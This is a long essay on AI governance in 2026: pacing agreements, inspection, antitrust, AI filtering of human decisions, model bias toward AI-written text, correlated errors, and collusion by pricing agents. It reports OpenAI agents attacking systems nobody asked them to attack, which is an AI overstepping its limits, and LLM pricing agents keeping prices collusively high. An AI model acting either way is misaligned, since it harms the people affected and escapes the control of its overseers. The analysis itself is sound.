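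Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that President Trump and six companies agreed on 29 September to a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. These are checks on how companies develop AI more than limits on how fast they do it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

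In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed a legal waiting period, of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic would meanwhile try a 14-day version on its own. It had also delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January.

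In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how long these measures would delay AI progress. By his estimate, a 14-day wait throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The 60-to-90-day wait would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. Postponing one pre-training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought that figure slightly too low.

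These are all medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. But it makes sense that the last one is small, because a company that postpones training can keep its researchers and existing AI working. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He made the generous assumption that six more generations of models would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the dangerous point. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, and older models would continue doing research during each wait.

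A defender of the policy could answer that the 14-day wait is practice for a longer one. Lifland, who wants a much longer wait, also thinks this practice is useful. An untested 90-day rule would raise awkward questions, such as which improvements count as a new model, and a company can answer some of them now, while the wait is only 14 days.

On the same day that Amodei published his proposal, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. These limits would change over time. By 8 December OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reports that they still disagreed about how to measure progress and when to slow down. Until they agree on a limit, neither can accuse the other of breaking it.

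The experts in the Delphi survey expected pragmatic efforts to more than halve the danger from competition. The efforts of 2026 are a modest start. They moved quickly from a staff letter to delays in training, but nearly all of the restraint was voluntary, and each company chose how much to hold back.

### Washington and Beijing

In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. China's foreign ministry was not receptive either. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, responded to Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI.

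Guo objected to how Americans had framed the idea and did not reject every possible limit. Amodei had made that framing hard to avoid, because he wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its chip export controls, and he says authoritarian states must not build AI first. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as an offer for both sides to slow down while America stays ahead.

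A smaller agreement may still be possible. In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline doesn't impose limits, but an agreement on limits can follow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and that August they signed a treaty with Britain banning most nuclear tests.

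People disagree about how much depends on China. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that careful choices within the United States could make the risk very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead over China, so an international deal is probably necessary. He favors the United States pausing AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and resuming only if negotiations fail.

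In the example of the shared disaster, this is a bet that A's waiting will change what B does. The bet would turn out badly if China used the pause to catch up. But without a pause, China never sees the restraint that might have persuaded it. People who worry about AI also disagree with one another about pausing. Amodei, for example, considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable.

### How slowly laws arrive

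A law could make companies slow down without their having to trust one another, if it passed in time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suggests that political institutions move far more slowly than AI. He notes that in four years AI went from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

Europe is a good example of the problem because it started early. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026, with an extra year for AI built into products such as machinery. In July 2026 an amendment moved those dates to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The first of these duties will take effect more than six and a half years after the proposal.

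The delay happened partly because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready, and a duty does little good if nobody knows how to meet it. But if legislators wait for good standards, the technology may have advanced by the time those standards are ready.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that a more basic problem than slowness is policy myopia, the habit of dealing with visible crises and neglecting larger dangers that build up out of sight. Sahoo thinks very capable AI would make this worse in three steps. AI systems that select news for the attention it attracts would make short, emotional crises look more urgent than structural ones. Governments would keep moving money and skilled staff to the latest crisis until they could no longer do long-term work. Meanwhile, the values built into AI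 systems early on would stay fixed, and people would have lost the ability to challenge them.

Suppose a ministry has ten analysts, and a unit of five studies how much the economy depends on AI agents. A scandal breaks, and three of the five go to deal with it. Another scandal breaks before they return, and one of the analysts resigns because the long-term work never gets finished. After a few years the unit can't do its job, even though nobody decided to close it.

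Sahoo simulated these effects with a set of linked equations. In the simulation, human institutions passed the point of no return in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a formal right to contest AI decisions. These dates depend on the equations and starting values that Sahoo chose, so they aren't evidence of when or whether this would happen. The mechanism is more persuasive, and its second step resembles the way some government departments lurch from one emergency to the next.

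Visible crises can also prompt governments and companies to prevent worse ones, a possibility that Sahoo's account barely allows for. Amodei said he changed his mind in 2026 partly because OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage.

States have also occasionally acted in time on a danger that ordinary people couldn't see. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to restrict the chemicals responsible in the Montreal Protocol of 1987. Those governments had some advantages that AI negotiators lack. A fairly small number of companies made the chemicals, substitutes were being developed, and no country expected to become dominant by producing more of the chemicals.

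### When competition rewards safety

Safety can improve even when companies compete, as it has in air travel. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that one airline passenger died for every 13.7 million boardings worldwide between 2018 and 2022, compared with one for every 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The United States stopped setting airline fares and routes in 1978, which made competition there much fiercer, and flying in the country kept getting safer.

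An airline that skips maintenance saves money until one of its planes crashes. Because everybody knows whose plane it was, passengers then avoid the airline, insurers charge it more and regulators may ground it. Carelessness also hurt Cruise's driverless taxi business.

The market had a lot of help. The United States deregulated fares but kept its safety rules, investigators published the causes of crashes, and manufacturers learned from one another's accidents. Even so, the system sometimes failed. To compete with a new Airbus model, Boeing updated its old 737 instead of designing a new plane. The updated version, the 737 MAX, had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people before regulators around the world grounded the plane.

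Amodei hopes for something similar in AI, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice compared with the benefit of attracting researchers, and giving up months of progress is a much larger sacrifice.

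Aviation is also a poor guide to slow loss of control, because many firms' agents may cause the harm together, so customers have no particular firm to leave. The aviation case is good reason to expect competition to reduce the failures that customers notice, but much weaker reason to expect it to reduce other failures.

### What an agreement would need

A company can make a conditional commitment to slow down for as long as its rivals do, much as an AI agent might keep human review only if its rival has the same policy. The company risks little if it can quickly detect cheating.

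OpenAI made an unusual promise of this type in its 2018 charter. If a careful project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. But OpenAI would have judged whether the condition had been met, so a rival could hardly plan around the promise. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't depend on what anyone else does. The two companies have no shared trigger, and they cannot write one while they disagree about how to measure progress.

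**Compute monitoring.** Training the most advanced AI takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of companies make nearly all of them. The data centres that house them can use as much electricity as a city. This makes computing power, or compute, easier to count than ideas or lines of code. Lifland favours capping the compute a company can use for AI research, and thinks this more promising than blocking models that become more capable without becoming safer. With a cap, two companies can agree on a number of chips without first agreeing on what makes a model safe.

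Inspectors would have to know how a company uses its chips, as well as how many it has. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and has agreed to use no more than 10,000 for research. If it secretly moves another 5,000 from serving customers to research, its total stays the same and its electricity bill may barely change. Researchers can also get more out of the same 10,000 chips as their methods improve, so the parties would need to lower the cap from time to time.

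Governments already have some of what they would need for an agreement to slow down, since the United States has to track advanced chips to control their export. But export controls exist to keep chips away from a rival, and no treaty commits the United States and China to count their own chips for each other's benefit.

**Inspection.** Someone has to inspect the companies from the inside. Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised to admit, who check whether it follows its own safety practices. Amodei points to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. On-site evaluators might notice a breach within days, fast enough for every race in the table above. Anthropic admits them voluntarily, but Amodei's proposed law would require every leading company to do so.

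Inspection between states is much further off, but it has precedents. After the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent thirteen years watching the gates of a Soviet missile factory, while Soviet inspectors watched one in Utah. They were looking for objects several metres long, but a trained model is a file, and an inspector who learned enough to check it might also learn how to copy it. Each government would have to give a rival's inspectors enough access to detect cheating without revealing the secrets it wanted to protect.

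**Antitrust clearance.** A joint slowdown looks a lot like an agreement between rivals to hold back their products, which competition law exists partly to prevent. On 21 September, nine days after the companies' show of unity, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit accusing them of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

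AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging," according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust shield, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse.

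The suspicion that companies use safety to justify limiting competition has some basis in history. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court refused to weigh safety against the loss of competition. An AI company that was already ahead could profit from a pause that kept newcomers out, whatever its leaders believed about the danger.

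A full antitrust exemption may not be necessary. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one, and many wanted guidance from the authorities instead. For example, the Justice Department can issue a business review letter, which tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the argument over an exemption suggests. Sharing test results is probably easy to defend, but an agreement on when to train or release the next model is much harder. A business review letter also would not stop customers from suing.

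A compulsory waiting period would avoid most of this trouble, because companies that obey the same law have not conspired. One of the Chamber's experts preferred a law, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to keep people safe. Amodei wants one too, and Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions were growing as power in Washington was about to change hands. Congress could require every American company to wait 90 days, but keeping the rule in force would still depend on either China's agreement or a long enough lead over Chinese companies that didn't wait.

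## Do AI systems come to supply most of what decisions rest on?

A 90-day wait would help people change course only if they knew what was going wrong, and much of what they read during it would come from AI. Language models already write reports, summarise them and rank the options in them, often working from text that other models wrote. A person who has the final say over a decision made this way can still have little influence on it.

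### A manager with a veto

Suppose the snack maker needs a new oat supplier and has kept its check-in, so a human manager must approve every contract. The decision goes through four steps:

1. Suppliers' agents write 200 offers.
2. The snack maker's agent discards the offers that miss its requirements and ranks the rest.
3. It negotiates price and delivery with the agents of the ten highest-ranked suppliers, then puts the three best offers on a one-page summary.
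4. The manager reads the page and picks one.

She can reject all three, so she has a veto. But 197 suppliers had lost before she read anything.

We can roughly measure each party's share of the choice by counting how many times they halved the options. Getting from 200 offers to 1 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 halvings. The agent cut 200 offers to 3, which is log₂(200/3), or about 6.1 halvings. The manager chose 1 of those 3, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 halvings. By this count, she did about a fifth of the choosing.

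The count can overstate the agent's share of the decision. If she told the agent exactly what to look for, some of its halvings are hers, and if 190 of the offers were hopeless, anybody would have rejected them. The count can also understate the agent's share, because her pick hardly matters if the last three offers are nearly identical.

Her veto also gives her less control the worse her alternative is. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal showed in 1978 that if voters must choose between a proposed budget and a much worse fallback, whoever writes the proposal can get a far bigger budget than most voters want. A manager with two days' worth of oats left is in the same position as those voters.

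Then the snack maker logs the manager's choice, and the agent uses the log to rank the next 200 offers. Suppose 20 of the 200 offers each time come from small local mills that the manager would have liked, but the agent ranks them low because they are short and plainly written. After ten contracts, the log contains ten purchases from large suppliers and none from a local mill. An agent that learns from this log will rank the mills even lower, because it treats the results of its own filtering as her preferences. The losing suppliers' agents also learn to copy the wording of the winning offers. Eventually the mills stop bidding. A new manager who checks the records to see what the company prefers will conclude that it prefers large suppliers.

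Nobody lied to either manager. The gradual disempowerment thesis depends on something like this happening in many institutions at once. That would require agents that filter information differently than the people they work for would, and enough AI in the process for the difference to matter.

### Whether models favour AI-written text

There is some evidence that a business could lose out because of how it writes, as the local mills did. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write rival descriptions. Each model then recommended one item from each pair, without labels showing who wrote each description. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, because some models tend to pick whatever comes first. They also asked 13 people to make the same kind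 of choice.

| Item and writer of the AI description | Models chose the AI description | People chose the AI description |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Papers, GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers, GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

The human column matters because the AI descriptions might be better. People also liked GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries, so the models may have preferred them partly for their quality. Quality can't easily explain the gap of 53 percentage points for products. However, the human sample was only 13 research assistants, and the models date from 2023 and 2024.

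If the snack maker's agent had the same preference, it could often produce shortlists with no human-written offers. Suppose people wrote half of the 200 offers and AI systems wrote the rest, all 200 were equally good, and each of the three places went to an AI-written offer 89% of the time. Then 0.89³, or about 70%, of shortlists would contain no human-written offer. Without the preference, about one in eight would.

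In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the same data to test whether models favour their own writing in particular or AI writing in general. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, given each writer's popularity and how much each chooser liked AI text (95% confidence interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the true figure could be zero. A shared taste is worse for the mills than self-preference would be, because a mill whose prose is rejected by one buyer's agent can expect other buyers' agents to reject it too.

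### Whether the preference survives in hiring

Hiring is a more realistic test, since applicants and employers already use the same models. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots were common and had language models rewrite only the opening summaries. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one.

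After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the larger models showed a "self-preference" of 67% to 82%, which is the gap between how often a model picked its own summary and how often it picked the human one. GPT-4o's 82% means that it picked its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, with four interviews for every ten résumés, applicants who had used the screening model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own.

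The evidence that screeners favour their own model's work over other models' is much weaker. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. With human raters' judgements as the measure of quality, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for its own work over another model's. This fits Żatuchin's result.

Simple fixes also reduced the bias. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who had written the text cut its self-preference from 82% to 61%, and the same instruction cut LLaMA 3.3's from 79% to 30%. Taking a majority vote between each model and two small models with little bias cut self-preference to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for LLaMA 3.3. Xu and colleagues warn that without a fix, the dominant model's style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, much as the log entrenched large suppliers.

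In these comparisons, the screening model saw only two summaries. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested screeners with and without the candidate's CV. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of the models scored them, for 414,000 evaluations in total. When the screeners saw only the letters, the most popular writer gained an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. When they also saw the CV, the largest gain was 0.12 points.

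The remaining bias could keep someone from getting a job. In the worst pairing of writing models, weaker candidates who used the model that screeners favored displaced 1.8 of 25 strong candidates. Applicants who used small free models on their own laptops did worst. Different screeners often rewarded the same features, such as how closely a letter matched the job advertisement.

A purchasing agent that compares prices and delivery dates would therefore probably be influenced less by prose than one that sees only sales copy. I don't expect this bias alone to exclude the mills. But an agent with no bias towards AI writing would still draw up the shortlist, and its standards for a good supplier could differ from the manager's.

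### How much of the material comes from AI

Surveys give the highest figures for AI use in job applications. In a survey of 590 job seekers reported by HRO Today, 84% said they used AI to edit their résumés and 66% said they used it to write cover letters. Usage records give a lower but older figure. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied more than five million cover letters from 2023 on the freelancing site Freelancer.com. After the site introduced an AI writing tool that April, workers used it for 16.8% of all letters. The records don't show who used ChatGPT instead.

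In hiring, employers and applicants each have a reason to use AI because the other does. Fortune (2025) reports that, partly because of AI tools, LinkedIn received over 45% more applications in a year, and an average of 11,000 a minute in June 2025. No recruiter can read at that rate, which gives employers a reason to automate. Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable* describes a survey in which more than half of the organisations used AI to recruit in 2025. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce describes another survey in which applicants turned to AI because they believed algorithms were screening them.

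Peer review, in which researchers judge one another's papers before publication, is the other setting with good data. Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained a detector on reviews from 2021 and ran it on later ones. At the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, the detector flagged 2 of 1,937 reviews from 2022 as AI-generated, none from 2023, 7% from 2024 and 20% from 2025. At the journal *Nature Communications*, it flagged 12% of reviews from 2025.

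Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors, got a similar figure from about 70,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference (Emi, 2025, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*). But *Sem-Detect* (2026) tested two detectors on the reviews of about 600 papers from that conference, and their results differed widely. Pangram's classed 24% of reviews as fully AI-written and another 32% as human reviews polished by AI, while the other detector's figures were 5% and 61%. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) also cites tests in which detectors mistook up to 40% of purely AI-written reviews for human ones.

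When the two categories are combined, the detectors give similar totals, with one finding some AI use in 56% of reviews and the other in 66%. Their results differ on how often a person formed the opinion and AI only tidied the English, which is what matters for control. The text alone may never settle this, because a reviewer can rewrite an opinion generated by AI, or dictate her own and have AI write it up.

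AI is writing more of the papers too. When NeurIPS (2026), another leading AI conference, checked 969 submissions to its track for opinion papers, a detector found signs of AI writing in every passage it examined in 273 of them. Submissions to the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled in a year to nearly 29,000, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The organisers added a labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) describes a possible closed loop in which AI-written papers get AI-written reviews.

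AI contributes to more than half the material in both settings, if the surveys and detectors are roughly right. That doesn't show that AI makes most of the judgements.

It also might not be bad if AI systems did come to supply most of what decisions rest on. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, argue that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. A journal that refused such reviews to keep people in charge could end up publishing worse science. The biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that one of their tests used ChatGPT to judge the reviews, and writes, citing earlier critics, that "AIs think alike".

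### Why agreement between models can mislead

Suppose the manager asks three AI systems whether the oat supplier is reliable. Each is right 90% of the time, and before asking she thinks the chances are even. All three say yes. She can't tell from these answers whether the systems' errors are independent, but the chance that the supplier is reliable depends on it. If the errors are independent, the chance is 0.9³/(0.9³ + 0.1³), or 99.9%. If all three systems run on the same model and always fail on the same cases, the chance is 90%, the same as after the first answer.

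Real models' errors are partly correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. Among human forecasters, the figure is usually between 0.1 and 0.3.

By a standard formula, if n equally accurate forecasters have errors with correlation r, their average forecast is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1 independent forecasters. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2, and adding more models with the same correlation cannot raise the total above 1/0.77, or about 1.3.

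Buying from different companies may not help much. GPT-4o and Claude come from rival companies, but their errors had the highest correlation of the three pairs, at 0.82. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.6 to 0.7 after the researchers reduced the influence of extreme values, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a set of over 350 models in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, the ones a careful company would buy.

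Taking a vote among models can even give worse answers than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 got only 84.3%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but correct models were sometimes outvoted because models that were wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

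*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found in a small exploratory test that GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same wrong answer to ten of the 15 science questions they both missed, about twice as many as chance would predict. Both models gave these shared wrong answers consistently when asked repeatedly, so repeating the questions would not have alerted a manager to the mistakes.

Models probably share errors because they learn from much of the same text. Some apparent shared errors could also come from mistakes in the answer key. The study of estimation questions found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key's answers and got nearly the same result without them.

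Extra systems do help when they make different mistakes. The majority vote in the résumé experiment worked because the two small models, though less capable, lacked the larger model's bias. The manager could learn more from phoning one of the supplier's other customers than from consulting a fourth AI system.

### The person who approves

The last step depends on whether the manager still thinks for herself. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how assistants affect people's judgement, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. All four researchers have ties to Anthropic or to the gradual disempowerment thesis.

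They looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs, replace the person's moral judgements, or take over personal decisions. To protect privacy, Claude rated the conversations on a scale from none to severe, and in a validation test over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The most common severe problem was the potential for false beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed somebody's delusion about a government plot. Severe cases of this kind made up 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

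The researchers also found signs that some of this harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted false beliefs and sometimes acted on them, and in 0.018% they had acted against their own values. Some had sent messages that Claude drafted and later regretted it. These figures are probably underestimates, since people who regret taking Claude's advice may not come back to say so. Users gave the worrying conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which suggests that user ratings won't get rid of the problem.

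The rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues studied one person with one assistant, not systems acting on one another. The purchasing manager could have entirely accurate beliefs about the three offers she was shown. A transcript of her conversation with the agent would show no sign of a problem and would not mention the missing mills.

### When people ignore the machine

The best counter-evidence is that people often don't follow software's recommendations. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues showed in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug safety alerts on their computers.

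People can also adapt without knowing where AI is involved. Employers on Freelancer.com couldn't see which cover letters came from an AI tool. Before the tool launched, employers were more likely to reply to a letter tailored to the job. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between tailoring and replies fell by 52% after the launch. The decline started in the first month and was largest among experienced employers. Employers had noticed that a good letter no longer meant much, and they paid more attention to workers' records instead. The correlation between replies and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%.

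This is good evidence that people don't passively accept whatever AI puts in front of them. But the employers who stopped trusting AI-written letters relied more on the reputation score, which is itself computed by software. The site calculates it from people's ratings in past reviews and uses it to decide the order in which employers see applicants. The change may also favour established workers over newcomers, who have no record.

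Someone who ignores a machine isn't necessarily in control either. A doctor who dismisses 90% of alerts may be exercising judgement, or may have stopped reading them. All of these people could also see what they were rejecting. The manager can turn down the three offers on her page, but she can't choose a mill if she doesn't know it made an offer.

### Measuring the human share of a decision

Companies often record how many recommendations their staff reject, but the number is hard to interpret. A manager who approves 99% of recommendations may have an excellent agent or may not be reading them. Airports add images of fake weapons to X-ray screens to check that staff are paying attention. The snack maker could likewise occasionally put a bad offer on the manager's page, such as one with a price ten times too high, and see whether she catches it.

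Companies can also use existing records to measure how long people spend on an AI's output before using it. Cui and colleagues timed how long workers spent between generating an AI letter and sending it. Most sent it with little or no editing. When a worker spent one standard deviation longer than they usually did, the chance of a job offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, an increase equal to about two-thirds of the average offer rate for AI-assisted applications. This suggests that human editing helped, though workers may also have spent longer on jobs that suited them. The measured time can also include time when the worker was doing something else.

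A more direct test is to change one participant and see whether the decision changes. Pagan and colleagues did this by keeping the candidates the same and changing only the model that wrote their letters. The snack maker could rerun 100 past purchases with a different manager, and again with a different agent. If a new manager changes the winning supplier in 8 cases and a new agent changes it in 45, the agent has far more influence. The new manager must also be free to rewrite the agent's instructions, or the test will miss the influence she has through them. Because agents don't always give the same answer twice, the company should also rerun the purchases with nothing changed, to see how often the winner changes anyway.

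An agent could do nearly all the choosing and still choose what the manager would have wanted. To check whether it does, the company could add a fourth offer to her page each time, picked at random from the 197 the agent discarded, without marking which it was. If she almost never picks it, the agent's filtering suits her. If she picks it a quarter of the time, the agent's three offers suit her no better than a random reject. A local mill would reach her page about once in ten purchases, so the log would start to contain some evidence of whether she likes them.

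All of these tests cover one manager in one company. In a multi-agent system, the supplier's sales manager may also be choosing from a page of options that an agent wrote from other agents' market reports. Every manager could pass every test without any of them knowing whether the oats existed. A company could therefore also count how many facts on its manager's page somebody had checked against something other than another AI system's output, for example by visiting the mill.

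## Do well-behaved systems add up to a well-behaved group?

The snack maker can test its purchasing agent for months and still not know how the agent will behave among other companies' agents. Developers have the same problem because they build and test AI systems in isolation, as Hammond and colleagues point out. Researchers have started to put agents together in small markets, shared fisheries and online forums to see how they behave as a group.

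Asking what would have prevented a group's failure helps identify its cause. The failure was incompetence if more capable agents would have done better, and misalignment if the agents were working against their owners' wishes. But sometimes the agents are capable and do what their owners want, and the failure comes from the owners' goals. Only this last kind of failure clearly supports the view that competition and interaction are themselves dangerous.

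### How two programs can learn to keep prices high

Sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other if each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses a simulated market with four firms. Each firm earns 0.20 a round if all charge the monopoly price, and 0.08 if they compete. A firm that undercuts the other three earns 0.34 for one round.

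Suppose the others respond by competing for one round before everyone returns to the high price. The cheat earns 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42 over the two rounds, slightly more than the 0.40 it would have earned by keeping to the high price. If they compete for two rounds, it earns 0.50 over three rounds instead of 0.60, so cheating loses money. The same kind of retaliation could hold two firms to an agreement on human review, but here it keeps prices high for customers.

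Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple programs could learn such behaviour by trial and error. They used a method called Q-learning. Each program could charge one of 15 prices, and it remembered what both firms had charged in the last round. That made 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, with 15 choices in each, so the program kept a table of 3,375 scores. A score estimated how much profit a choice would eventually bring. After each round the program updated one score:

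new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to future rewards. The program usually picked the price with the highest score but sometimes picked one at random, which it did less often over time.

The last term captures the effect of retaliation. If the rival tends to answer a price cut with low prices, even the best choice after a cut earns little, so the score for cutting falls without anyone having to program a threat.

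Across 1,000 sessions at each setting, pairs of these programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit a monopolist could have made over competing firms. High prices alone don't prove collusion, since the programs might have failed to learn that cutting prices pays. So Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and then both prices gradually climbed back. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. When the programs gave much less weight to future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared, as one would expect if the threat of retaliation had been holding prices up.

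The programs took about 850,000 rounds to settle at a typical setting, which is 97 years if prices change once an hour. Prices began to rise much earlier, however. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, describes work in which the collusion disappeared once the programs experimented enough. It also finds little evidence that Q-learning is an important method among firms that set prices by algorithm. The slowness may not be a lasting obstacle. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced learning programs reached collusive prices much faster in the same simple market, though only in some runs.

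### What language models do in the same market

A language model doesn't need 850,000 rounds, because it was trained on a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in charge of two competing firms for 300 rounds. Each copy saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and didn't mention collusion or retaliation. The two copies could not send each other messages.

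Prices rose well above the competitive level in these experiments, and how far they rose depended on wording that few managers would question. Agents told more than once not to do anything to undermine profit set higher prices than agents told that a lower price usually sells more. The first group's profits were close to a monopolist's.

Fish and colleagues also tested why the prices stayed up. They restarted the simulation from an early round, after replacing an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This experiment is better evidence than the agents' explanations alone, because a model's stated reasons don't always match what drives its choices.

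In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, in a market where the competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price 1.92. The two firms together made 43% of the extra profit available to a monopolist. After two years of progress in AI, the model still did not price competitively, and there was no reason to expect it to, since doing so would have earned its owner less.

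These agents did what their owners asked. A shopkeeper who uses one to maximise profit earns more, and may not know that customers are paying a collusive price. ChatGPT answered no when Fish and colleagues asked whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers.

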